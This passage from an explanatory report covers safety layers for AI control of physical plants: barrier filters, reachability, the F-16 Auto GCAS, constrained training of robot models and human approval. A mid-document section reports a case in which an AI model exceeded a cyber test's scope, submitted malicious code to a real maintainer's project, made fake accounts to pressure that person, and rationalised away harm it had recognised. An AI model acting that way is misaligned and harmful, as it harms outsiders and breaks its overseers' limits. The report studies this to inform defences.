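The designer chooses the constant *k*. A larger value lets the tank fill faster and delays the intervention until the level is closer to the limit.

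The choice of *h* requires more thought when a command takes time to have an effect. A robot's motors change its acceleration, and acceleration does not appear in the rate at which the distance to an obstacle changes. A barrier made from distance alone therefore gives the filter nothing to adjust. The barrier has to include speed as well, for example

*h* = 2*bd* − *v*²,

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is the speed towards it and *b* is the strongest braking available. This *h* reaches zero exactly when full braking would only just stop the robot in time. For the warehouse robot, with *v* = 1.2 and *b* = 1.6, that happens at 0.45 metres.

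#### What the tank proof assumes

The curve above is for a filter that updates the inflow continuously. If the filter instead held the inflow at 0.2 for three minutes, the water would rise by 0.3 metres and spill. With *k* = 0.5, the filter has to recalculate at least every two minutes.

It also assumes a correct depth reading, and an outflow of 0.1. If the outlet is blocked, the filter will still add 0.1 to its cap for water that is no longer leaving, and the tank will overflow in just under a minute and a half. The standard remedy is to require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. If the outflow could be anything from 0 to 0.1, the worst case is 0 and the cap becomes

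*a* ≤ 0.5 × (2.0 − *s*).

With this cap, the tank cannot spill even if the outlet is blocked. But at 1.8 metres the cap equals the normal outflow of 0.1, so a tank with a working outlet can never fill beyond that depth, and its top tenth goes unused.

Hsu and colleagues distinguish such robust guarantees from probabilistic ones, which allow failures with a small stated probability. They consider a probabilistic guarantee reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car. Many serious road hazards are extreme and rare, so a system can handle them badly every time and still have good statistics. A robust guarantee avoids this problem only for hazards within its bounds. If the tank's designer never considered that a second pipe might leak into the tank, the proof does not cover that leak.

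### Reachable sets and predictive filters

Reachability analysis calculates every state the plant could enter, given a range of possible disturbances. Suppose the tank is at 1.8 metres, the inflow is 0.2 for one minute, and the outflow is somewhere between 0 and 0.1. The final depth is then between 1.9 and 2.0 metres, so the filter can pass the command. With an inflow of 0.3, the range is 2.0 to 2.1, and the filter has to reject it.

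Engineers can also work backwards from failures to find every state from which some disturbance could make failure unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest safe set. This analysis requires a model of the plant and bounds on the disturbances, and the computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the tank, with one variable, requires 100 points, while an aircraft described by eight variables requires 10<sup>16</sup>.

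For larger plants, engineers usually accept an approximation of the reachable states that is too big rather than too small. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that, for certain systems, encloses all the reachable states in a box, using a single simulation with twice as many variables as the original model. The box contains some states that the plant can never reach, so the filter will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

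At each step, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of commands that begins at or near the AI's proposed command, respects every constraint and ends in a state already known to be safe. It needs only one such sequence and doesn't have to cover every possible future. If it finds one, it sends the first command and searches again at the next step. Otherwise, it continues with the last sequence it found. The filter needs a model of the plant, a set of safe final states and an optimiser that reliably finishes within the control cycle. It can account for dangers that a simple barrier function would miss, but the search may take too long for a fast machine with a small computer.

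Hobbs and colleagues simulate a system that combines a predictive search with a Simplex switch. A 50-kilogram spacecraft has to stay at least 500 metres from another spacecraft and slow down as it approaches. Every second, an optimiser checks whether the proposed thrust would still leave a route to an orbit that stays far enough away without thrust. If not, the spacecraft takes the first step of an escape route from its current position instead.

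### Auto GCAS

The most persuasive evidence for limits computed from physics comes from fighter aircraft, where the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 is a Simplex design. It repeatedly predicts the aircraft's recovery path and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

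In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Automatic warnings sounded in the cockpit. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, noticed the danger in good time but had no way to move the student's controls and could only order the student by radio to recover. At about the moment of the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS took control and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

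The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot said during development that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the pilots' timing that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. The system also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and when equipment it depends on has failed.

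Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, reports that the software made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights with no failures. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the software, and the Arizona recovery was its fourth confirmed save.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, the most recent in July 2020. A separate AFRL page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives totals of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in crashes where the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 fatalities.

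The 98% is an estimate of what the system can do, and the saves are judgements about what would otherwise have happened. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one, in June 2020, when a disoriented pilot over Alaska had rolled the aircraft past vertical. In one of the disputed incidents, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered unaided. The totals also leave out flying hours and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Still, in a case like the Arizona dive, there is little doubt that the system prevented a crash.

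The F-22's software treats a minimum altitude set by the pilot as a fixed floor, whereas on the F-16 and F-35 the recovery altitude changes with the ground below. A fixed floor works well over the sea. Over mountains, it must either clear the highest peak, which rules out flying in the valleys, or lie below some of the peaks and offer no protection from them.

Demand for the system continues. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. In Taiwan, an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. The defence ministry then wrote to the head of the US Air Force asking for faster work on Auto GCAS for that model, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). New flight software for it has been in testing since July.

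This approach suits aircraft unusually well because engineers understand the flight physics, the terrain changes slowly enough to map, and one manoeuvre resolves nearly every case. A plant with several hazards may need fallbacks that conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. One modular design deals with the more urgent threat first, so it avoids the ground but may cross the boundary. A system that considers both threats together could find a turn that avoids both, but it costs more to build.

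### A gradual filter on an F-16

Auto GCAS takes over completely for a few seconds in an emergency. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that shares control with the pilot, so that an aircraft can fly along the edge of its limits for minutes at a time. They believe the test was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

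Their fallback is a level turn through 180 degrees. The software simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state and finds the smallest safety margin along the way, *h*. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

actual command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback command,

where *λ* = *e*<sup>−*βh*</sup> as long as *h* is positive, and *β* sets how sharply the blend changes. Far from any limit, *λ* is almost zero and the pilot has full control. At the limit, *λ* is 1 and the fallback has full control. On the tank, with *β* = 5 per metre, a fallback inflow of 0.1 and 0.2 metres of space left, *λ* is about 0.37 and the proposed 0.5 becomes 0.35. Blending avoids the optimisation step and some difficult derivatives, which makes it practical for an aircraft model with eight variables. It does not guarantee the smallest possible change to the command.

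In September 2024, the team tested the system on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for testing flight software. They completed 14 test points over five flights. The pilot tried to break the limits, which is a harder test than ordinary flying.

In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and it did so while the pilot pushed it first towards the ceiling and then towards the floor. In other tests, the pilot flew at the edge of a forbidden area and tried to roll towards it, and the software held the aircraft parallel to the boundary. The last test combined a boundary, a floor and a limit on g-forces, and the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break them.

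Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The software kept its command between 0.2 and 4 g, but the aircraft's actuators behave in a more complicated way than the simple delay in the model. Restricting the command to a narrower range would have kept the measured force within the limits. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind.

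The aircraft also bobbed up and down slightly near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the fallback. The system began to intervene further from the floor than necessary, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered. Singletary runs 3Laws, which sells safety software for robots, although the paper itself discloses these problems.

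A human pilot flew all of these tests, although the VISTA can also fly under AI control. This matters less than it might seem, because the mathematics doesn't depend on who issues the command. But an AI could reach combinations of speed and attitude that a human pilot wouldn't try, and the simple model may be less accurate there.

### Plans that go back to the model for revision

A filter can trim an inflow from 0.5 to 0.2 because 0.2 is the nearest safe value, but a plan such as "close the feed valve, drain the vessel, then restart the pump" has no obvious nearest safe version. Removing an unsafe step may leave a plan that is worse than both the original and no plan at all. For such cases, researchers have tried a loop in which software simulates the language model's plan, checks the result and, if the plan fails, sends it back and asks for another.

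For the tank, the model proposes 0.5 and the simulator predicts that water will reach the rim in 30 seconds. The checker rejects the plan and returns that prediction to the model. If the model then proposes 0.2 for one minute, the predicted depth is 1.9 and the plan passes. The checker uses the rules only to accept or reject each plan, whereas a barrier filter uses them to choose the replacement.

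*From Detection to Action* builds on a 2025 system in which language-model agents regulated an industrial temperature. The agents read the sensors, chose actuator settings in ordinary language and checked those choices against the plant's expected behaviour. The system showed that a language model could take part in a control loop.

The 2026 fault-recovery system divides the work among several agents. One group of components detects the fault and uses a diagram of the plant's operating states to plan a route back to normal operation. Another turns the route into commands, such as opening a valve or changing a setpoint. A digital copy of the plant then simulates the commands, and fixed code with no language model in it runs the safety checks on the simulated result.

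To help the model plan, the system stores the plant's engineering documents as a graph that connects each piece of equipment to its functions, faults and limits. An agent can follow the links from a faulty pump to the valves that isolate it, instead of searching the text for mentions of the pump. This improves the proposals, but the system's limited guarantee comes from the simulation and the checks.

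The researchers tested the system on a simulated mixing unit that follows a sequence of separate steps and a simulated stirred-tank reactor under continuous feedback control. They used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and report that the agents found valid recovery plans quickly enough for both processes. These models are modest by the standards of late 2026, so the result suggests that the method does not depend on an exceptionally capable one. However, all the tests were in simulation, where the digital copy can match the simulated plant far more closely than it would match a working one.

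Such a loop can be used only where there is enough time for it. A slow chemical process may leave time for several attempts, but a robot about to hit a person does not. The plant keeps changing while the model answers and the simulator runs, so the tank's valve has to stay at a safe setting until a plan passes. In *From Detection to Action*, the safety fallback takes over at a set deadline.

Revision also gives the model more chances to get a dangerous plan past the simulator. Suppose the simulator wrongly accepts one in every hundred dangerous plans. A model that submits ten different dangerous plans, each with an independent chance of slipping through, has nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one accepted. Real attempts would not be independent, and feedback could steer the model either towards safe plans or towards gaps in the simulator. A simulation of one expected future is also a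 weaker check than a reachable set, which covers every disturbance within its bounds. Engineers can let the model revise its plan and still pass each resulting command through a barrier filter or an independent interlock before it reaches the equipment.

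## The case for training safety into the model

A barrier filter or an interlock does not stop the model from proposing dangerous commands. When the level is near the tank's rim, the filter cuts a proposed inflow of 0.5 to 0.2, but the model outputs 0.5 again at the next step. Supporters of training-time safety prefer a model that reduces the inflow itself.

One argument for training safety into the model is that the model can avoid danger earlier than many filters, which receive one command at a time and have nothing to correct until the next command is dangerous. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated robot that has to get past a rectangular obstacle. A filter that checks only the next action prevents the collision, but the robot often takes a long detour or gets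 stuck because the model keeps outputting forward commands and the filter keeps blocking them. A model that had learned to avoid obstacles would have steered to one side much earlier. Predictive filters also look ahead, but they can predict only what their plant model can represent.

A trained model may also respond to hazards that nobody wrote down. The proof for the tank did not cover a second pipe leaking into it, but a model trained on many different faults might lower its inflow command whenever the level rises faster than the flow meter reading can explain. Homes and warehouses contain far more hazards than a tank. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots, argues that barrier functions need precise geometry and carefully calibrated cameras, which are impractical for vision-language-action (VLA) models in unfamiliar surroundings. A barrier based on distance also treats a cushion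 and a glass vase alike unless an engineer specifies the difference, while a model trained on millions of images and captions may already distinguish them.

Finally, a model that has learned about a danger can look for another way to do its task, whereas a filter can only change or refuse the model's chosen method. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes training safety into the model as handling the task and safety within one training objective, instead of adding a filter at deployment.

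### Rewards, costs and a budget

Researchers usually express that objective as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the model chooses an action and receives a reward *r*<sub>t</sub> for progress on the task and a cost *c*<sub>t</sub> for harm. For a robot, the cost might be 1 in each step in which it touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The model's way of choosing actions is its policy, *π*. Training searches for the policy that maximises

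E[Σ *γ*<sup>t</sup> *r*<sub>t</sub>] subject to E[Σ *γ*<sup>t</sup> *c*<sub>t</sub>] ≤ *d*.

E means the average over all the runs the policy might produce. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count for less. The budget *d* is the average cost the designers will accept.

It is hard to impose such a constraint directly on a large neural network, so most methods use the Lagrangian form:

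min<sub>λ≥0</sub> max<sub>π</sub> E[Σ *γ*<sup>t</sup> (*r*<sub>t</sub> − *λc*<sub>t</sub>)] + *λd*.

Here *λ* is a price, the amount of reward that the model loses for each unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy and the price together. After each batch of runs, the price becomes

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *α*(average cost − *d*)),

where *α* sets how quickly it moves. *SafeDojo* uses a budget of 0.2 and an *α* of 0.05. If the average cost in a batch is 0.5, the price rises by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. Once the average falls below 0.2, the price falls too, and the model can pursue the task more freely. With a fixed penalty, the designer would have to guess the right price. If it is too low, the model accepts collisions to finish the task, and if it is too high, the robot may hardly move.

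#### What a bound on an average permits

The budget limits the average cost across runs, so a single run can exceed it many times over. Suppose the cost for the tank is the number of litres spilled, with a budget of 1 and no discounting. One policy spills a litre in every run, while another spills nothing in 99 of every 100 runs and 100 litres in the other. Both have an average cost of 1 and satisfy the constraint, though a spill of 100 litres could do far more damage than a spill of one.

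A budget of zero would rule out both policies in theory, because costs are never negative and so average zero only if spills have zero probability. But training has to estimate the average from a limited number of runs. If a policy spills once in 10,000 runs on average, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 training runs will include no spills. The estimated cost is then zero, so training does not increase the penalty for spills.

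Discounting creates a further gap. With *γ* = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start.

*SafeDojo* also defines cost in a way that allows some contact. It predicts the probability of contact at each step and averages the 16 highest values in a run. A run in which contact is certain in three steps and there is no risk in the others therefore has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget of 0.2. A barrier filter with an accurate model of the obstacle would have blocked the first of those contacts.

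### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained training to VLA models. They expressed safety requirements as costs, put the robot in situations likely to provoke unsafe behaviour, and trained the model to keep the costs below a set limit. They then tested it on scenarios aimed at known weaknesses. Provoking failures partly addresses the sampling problem, because a danger that would appear once in 10,000 ordinary runs may appear often in scenes built to produce it.

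The Safety-CHORES benchmark uses a simulated home robot with two cameras and 20 possible actions. In some tasks the robot only has to reach a place, and in others it also has to fetch an object. The hazards include blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

Zhang and colleagues report an 83.58% improvement in safety over the best previous method, while task performance rose by 3.85%. They also report that the safe behaviour held when scenes changed in ways not included in training. So constrained training does not have to make a robot worse at its job. The safety figure is relative, however, and does not show how much danger remains.

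*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) provides some of the missing figures because it used SafeVLA as a baseline. In 200 simulated runs of the navigation task, SafeVLA reduced the average safety cost per run from 13.2 to 1.82 (86%), which is close to the original claim. In the fetching task, it reduced the average only from 14.1 to 8.98 (36%). The robot reached its goal without a violation in 59% of navigation runs and 34% of fetching runs. Tayal and Nambi had an interest in beating SafeVLA, but they used its exact procedure for updating the policy on these two tasks.

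### ShieldVLA

Tayal and Nambi's main objection to SafeVLA is that it applies the same penalty weight, *λ*, to risk everywhere. When collisions in narrow passages raise *λ*, the increase also affects what the model learns about open floor, where caution has little value. The weight can also oscillate during training instead of settling.

Their method, ShieldVLA, uses a "safety critic", a second neural network that estimates whether the robot can still stay safe. Let *ℓ*(*s*) be a safety margin that is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. The critic approximates

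*V*(*s*) = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>t≥0</sub> *γ*<sup>t</sup> *ℓ*(*s*<sub>t</sub>),

which is the worst moment of the best available future. If *V* is zero or positive, some sequence of actions keeps the robot safe. If it is negative, every sequence eventually leads to a violation. The warehouse robot that is too close to an obstacle to brake in time still has a positive margin but a negative *V*.

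This is the reachability analysis of the previous section in a different form. The critic learns the safe set from experience instead of computing it from a model of the plant, so it can work with camera images, which have far too many variables for a grid. But its output is only an estimate and lacks the guarantee that comes with the exact value.

During training, the critic scores the action that the model would take in each situation. If the score is above a threshold, the model learns only from the task reward. Otherwise, it learns only to choose actions with a higher safety score. The robot therefore learns to pursue its goal on open floor and to recover when it is close to danger.

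The safety margins come from another AI model, which looks at camera frames and answers a short list of questions. In the tests with a simulated car and a wheeled robot, the model rates how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether they are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. Software combines the ratings and calibrates them against a single label for each run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. This lets designers include hazards that are easier to describe in words than in geometry.

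After training, the VLA model runs without a critic or a run-time filter. The table shows the results over 200 runs in each of five simulated environments. "Success" means reaching the goal without a violation, and "cost" is the average safety cost per run. The last column shows a model with no safety training that runs with VisionCBF, a run-time filter that uses a barrier function learned from images.

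| Environment | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Run-time filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 22% success, cost 2.66 | 32% success, cost 1.30 | 18% success, cost 1.31 |
| Wheeled robot indoors | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.90 | 38%, 12.1 |
| Home robot, navigation | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 | 24%, 1.22 |
| Home robot, fetching | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 | 18%, 6.34 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.50 | 29%, 6.80 |

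Tayal and Nambi report that, compared with SafeVLA, ShieldVLA reduced cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The table supports the success-rate figure, but it shows a 55% reduction in total cost across the five environments, or 47% if each environment's percentage reduction counts equally.

Violations remain in every environment. Between 32% and 68% of ShieldVLA's runs did not succeed. Some of those runs may have been harmless failures to reach the goal, so the share with a violation is unclear. Tayal and Nambi write that the method achieved zero cost in the car task, but their table gives 1.30. These results are a clear advance on SafeVLA but nowhere near good enough for equipment that can injure someone.

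The comparison with the run-time filter supports both sides. The filtered model violated safety constraints less than SafeVLA in all five environments, and slightly less than ShieldVLA in home navigation. But its success rate was lower than ShieldVLA's in every environment, by 44 percentage points in home navigation. Supporters of training would expect this when a filter keeps interrupting a model that wasn't trained to work with it, and some researchers train the model with the filter on for this reason. The remaining violations also show that a barrier learned from images lacks the guarantee of one computed from known physics.

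ShieldVLA also faces a trade-off between safety and usefulness. In one variant, the critic learned from a simple record of collisions instead of the detailed ratings. For the wheeled robot, the cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80, but success dropped from 54% to 31%. The robot arm showed the same pattern.

#### New colours, new lighting, rare events

Tayal and Nambi also changed the colours and lighting of the scenes after training. With both changed, SafeVLA's cost for the wheeled robot rose from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 10.7. In home navigation, SafeVLA's cost rose from 1.82 to 3.27, while ShieldVLA's fell from 1.44 to 0.77. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic becomes more conservative when images are unfamiliar and steers the robot into recovery. This explanation is puzzling because the critic is not used after training.

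The tests changed only what the robot's cameras recorded. A heavier load, worn brakes or a wet floor would change how the robot moves, and these results show little about how either model would perform under those conditions.

Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that their critic needs plenty of experience near the boundary of the safe set, which is hard to obtain when unsafe events are very rare. This is a serious limitation for industrial use, because the worst accidents in a well-run plant are very rare. They ran all their experiments in simulation and name tests on physical robots as a next step.

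### Practising inside a learned simulation

A real robot cannot collide with things thousands of times to learn how to avoid them. *SafeDojo* therefore moves the practice into a "world model", a network that takes the current image and a proposed series of commands and generates video of what would happen. For each situation, the VLA model tries 16 candidate runs inside this generated video. One small network scores task progress and another predicts the probability of contact at each step. Constrained training then favours runs that are both successful and safe.

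For each group of tasks, the networks learned about collisions from 1,500 simulated runs, half of which included a collision. To adapt the system to a real robot arm, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations for each task and needed no unsafe data from the arm.

On a simulated benchmark with obstacles near the target object, *SafeDojo* raised the rate of safe success by 8.25 percentage points over the best competing method. When the obstacles were in places it had not encountered in training, it did only about as well as the strongest method that learns without a world model. On a real robot arm, it had the best average results across five tasks, which is encouraging because much of the other evidence for safety training in robots comes only from simulation.

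With this method, the robot learns to avoid the collisions that the world model predicts, so its safety depends partly on how accurate those predictions are. If the generated video shows a hand passing safely through a gap that is too narrow, the robot may learn to try it. Errors also build up in long runs, because the world model generates new frames from its own imperfect earlier ones.

### Correcting actions while the model generates them

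English and colleagues place the constraint in the middle of the model's computation. Their July 2026 method needs no retraining and uses the same kind of barrier condition as an external filter.

It works with VLA models that generate movements by "flow matching". Such a model starts with random numbers and refines them, here in ten steps, into a plan of ten future actions. At every refinement step, the method does the following:

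1. It adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper will be after each action.
2. It calculates the clearance *B*<sub>j</sub> between the gripper and each obstacle at each predicted position *j*, after subtracting a safety margin of one centimetre.
3. It checks that the clearance never shrinks too quickly, using the condition *B*<sub>j</sub> ≥ (1 − *γ*)*B*<sub>j−1</sub>. With *γ* = 0.9 (here a barrier setting, not a discount factor), each action may use up at most 90% of the remaining clearance.
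4. If the condition fails, it finds the smallest change to the plan that restores it, and feeds the corrected plan into the next refinement step.

Because the model continues from the corrected plan, it can adjust the remaining movements to match. If the sixth action would hit a bottle, the correction can change the first five slightly instead of forcing a sharp swerve at the last moment. Each correction takes less than a millisecond.

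On the same simulated benchmark that *SafeDojo* used, the unmodified model avoided collisions in only 18.7% of runs and completed the task in 50.9%. AEGIS, a filter that corrects each finished action, raised those figures to 77.9% and 68.1%. The method from English and colleagues reached 82.8% and 81.6%. Its gain over AEGIS was largest on long tasks, where completion rose from 43.75% to 76.75%. It took somewhat longer, averaging 300 steps per run compared with 262 for AEGIS.

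The small difference in collisions and the large difference in completed tasks suggest that acting earlier mainly helps the robot finish its work. Collisions still occurred in about one run in six. The barrier covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things, and the simplified shapes sometimes underestimate the clearance needed. On one task, the method avoided collisions in 46% of runs, against 78% for AEGIS. The method also took exact obstacle positions from the simulator, so it depends on a geometric description of the scene, as an external filter does, and would not respond to a hazard missing from that description.

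### Recognising a harm and causing it anyway

Language models understand a much wider range of dangers than a model trained only to avoid collisions. They can explain why mixing two chemicals is hazardous or why a relief valve should stay open. Training-time safety depends on them also acting on this understanding, and a recent investigation gives reason to doubt that they do.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real person's software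 project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

In October, the follow-up *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the moment before the attack without internet access. Long tasks produce more text than a model can hold, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

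With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with all 16 edits it attacked in every run where it continued the task. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models the researchers tested, including models from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they had called the attack harmful. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

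The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how this happens. In 43% to 89% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, there was no mention of harm to real people in that reasoning. In others, the model used bad arguments to dismiss the harm. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues classified 15 types of bad argument, and every argument they observed favoured continuing the attack. They suspect that training to complete tasks is the cause, but they don't have enough information about the training to be sure.

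This evidence comes from hacking challenges, and nobody has run the same experiment on an industrial plant. An equivalent error there would be to dismiss an alarm as a drill or a faulty sensor because the task requires the pump to keep running. Joo and Kim's agent made a similar but milder error when it blamed the plant for setpoint changes that it had never made. A model that answers every question about hazards correctly may still act differently several hours into a difficult task, so the plant's owner has to test the model's actions as well as its answers.

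Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios, and the results give some hope for training. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. They may have behaved well because of that suspicion, so the researchers could not credit the improvement to better training.

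AISI's own response relied on limits outside the model. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

### Inspecting and changing a limit

Suppose an inspector finds a crack in the tank's wall and the water must now stay below 1.6 metres. The engineer who maintains a gate recalculates its thresholds, edits a few numbers and reruns the tests. The owner of a safety-trained model has to change the cost function, retrain the model and repeat the evaluation. Even then, an inspector cannot confirm the new limit by reading a line in the model.

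*VLSA* (2025), the paper that introduced AEGIS, cites this expense as a reason to avoid retraining and adds that such methods are hard to apply to existing VLA models. A language model can at least receive the new limit in its written instructions at almost no cost, but the APEXA trials showed that it may not always follow them.

| | Training-time safety | Command-layer limits |
|---|---|---|
| **What the limit constrains** | The model's behaviour, usually as an average cost over many runs | Each command before it reaches the plant |
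| **Strength of guarantee** | A measured rate of violations, with no guarantee for a single run | For fixed rules, certainty that no forbidden command passes. For a safety filter, a proof that the plant stays safe if the plant model, disturbance bounds and state estimate are right |
| **Who can inspect it** | Testers can observe behaviour, but nobody can read the rule in the model | Any competent engineer can read fixed rules. A safety filter needs a control specialist |
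| **Cost of changing a rule** | New data or costs, retraining and a full new evaluation | An edit and a retest for fixed rules. A safety filter may also need a new safe set and proof |
| **Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions** | May avoid hazards that nobody listed, but may also fail without warning | Enforces the same limits, but gives no protection against hazards that the rules or plant model omit |

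## The case for keeping a person between the model and the plant

Suppose the water tank is empty because a contractor is inside it, repairing the wall. The level sensor reads zero, so the fixed gate and the barrier filter would both allow an inflow of 0.5 cubic metres a minute. An operator who had signed the contractor's work permit would refuse the command. The site should also lock the inlet valve during such work, but that also requires someone to know about the job.

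People who favour human approval want the AI to advise and a person to command. Their best argument is that people know things the sensors don't measure and nobody thought to write down. The building managers in Luo and colleagues' cooling trials struggled to list every constraint in advance, but could easily tell when something was wrong. A person approving commands only has to recognise a bad one, which doesn't require a complete list. CISA and its eight partner agencies advise plant owners to train staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings and their own senses.

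Approval also makes it clearer who is responsible. If an operator approves an inflow and the tank spills, investigators can ask who authorised it and what that person knew. If the AI acted alone, the fault might lie with the model's developer, the equipment supplier, the company that connected the two or the plant's owner. Guidance from CISA and its partners states that, ultimately, "humans are responsible for functional safety." The agencies want owners to settle each party's role beforehand and to log the AI under an identity separate from any human user's.

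Making the decisions every day also keeps operators in practice, so they can still set the inflow when the model fails.

### What government agencies advise

The most direct government advice on AI in OT is the joint guidance of December 2025, in which CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can give operators plausible but false information. Under this advice, a plant could still use a language model to suggest a more efficient water temperature, provided something else determines whether the temperature is safe.

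The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. If an AI only makes recommendations, owners can review them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. The agencies are warier of AI that influences control directly, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

The agencies also prefer network designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no standing connection back. For the tank, the depth reading would leave through a one-way link. The model would recommend an inflow of 0.2 on a screen, and an operator would type the value into the control system. Neither the model nor an attacker who controlled it could change the valve setting unless the operator entered the recommended value. This is a stronger barrier than an approval button in software, which a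 bug or an attacker might bypass.

It would also rule out most of the systems described earlier, including Google's autonomous cooling, which sent its actions back to the data centre. The agencies state this part as a preference, so a plant can depart from it and still follow the rest.

They advise owners to make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds for when it should.

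The document states that it imposes no requirements. A press release from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), one of the document's nine authors, summarises the advice more loosely. It recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions" and pushing data out "where appropriate". An owner could follow that summary and still let an AI adjust routine setpoints on its own.

#### Zero trust and incident readiness

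Two later documents add less than their subjects might suggest. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four US departments and agencies, explains how to run a plant's network on the assumption that an intruder is already inside. It does not mention AI, but several of its measures would restrict an AI's path to the equipment:

- Engineers can set read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so an AI could read the tank's depth without being able to change the inflow.
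- Control systems and safety systems sit on separate parts of the network.
- A user with special privileges gets access only when needed and for a limited time.
- Engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review a proposed change before a manager authorises it.

The full review suits a new controller program far better than a new inflow, because it takes much longer than most setpoints stay useful.

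In the same guide, CISA and its co-authors note that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. On such a network, a controller may be unable to tell whether an operator approved a command. An approval step therefore protects the plant only if the AI has no other route to the controller.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) covers highly capable AI agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test these agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy them. A footnote lists unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators as a possible "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits.

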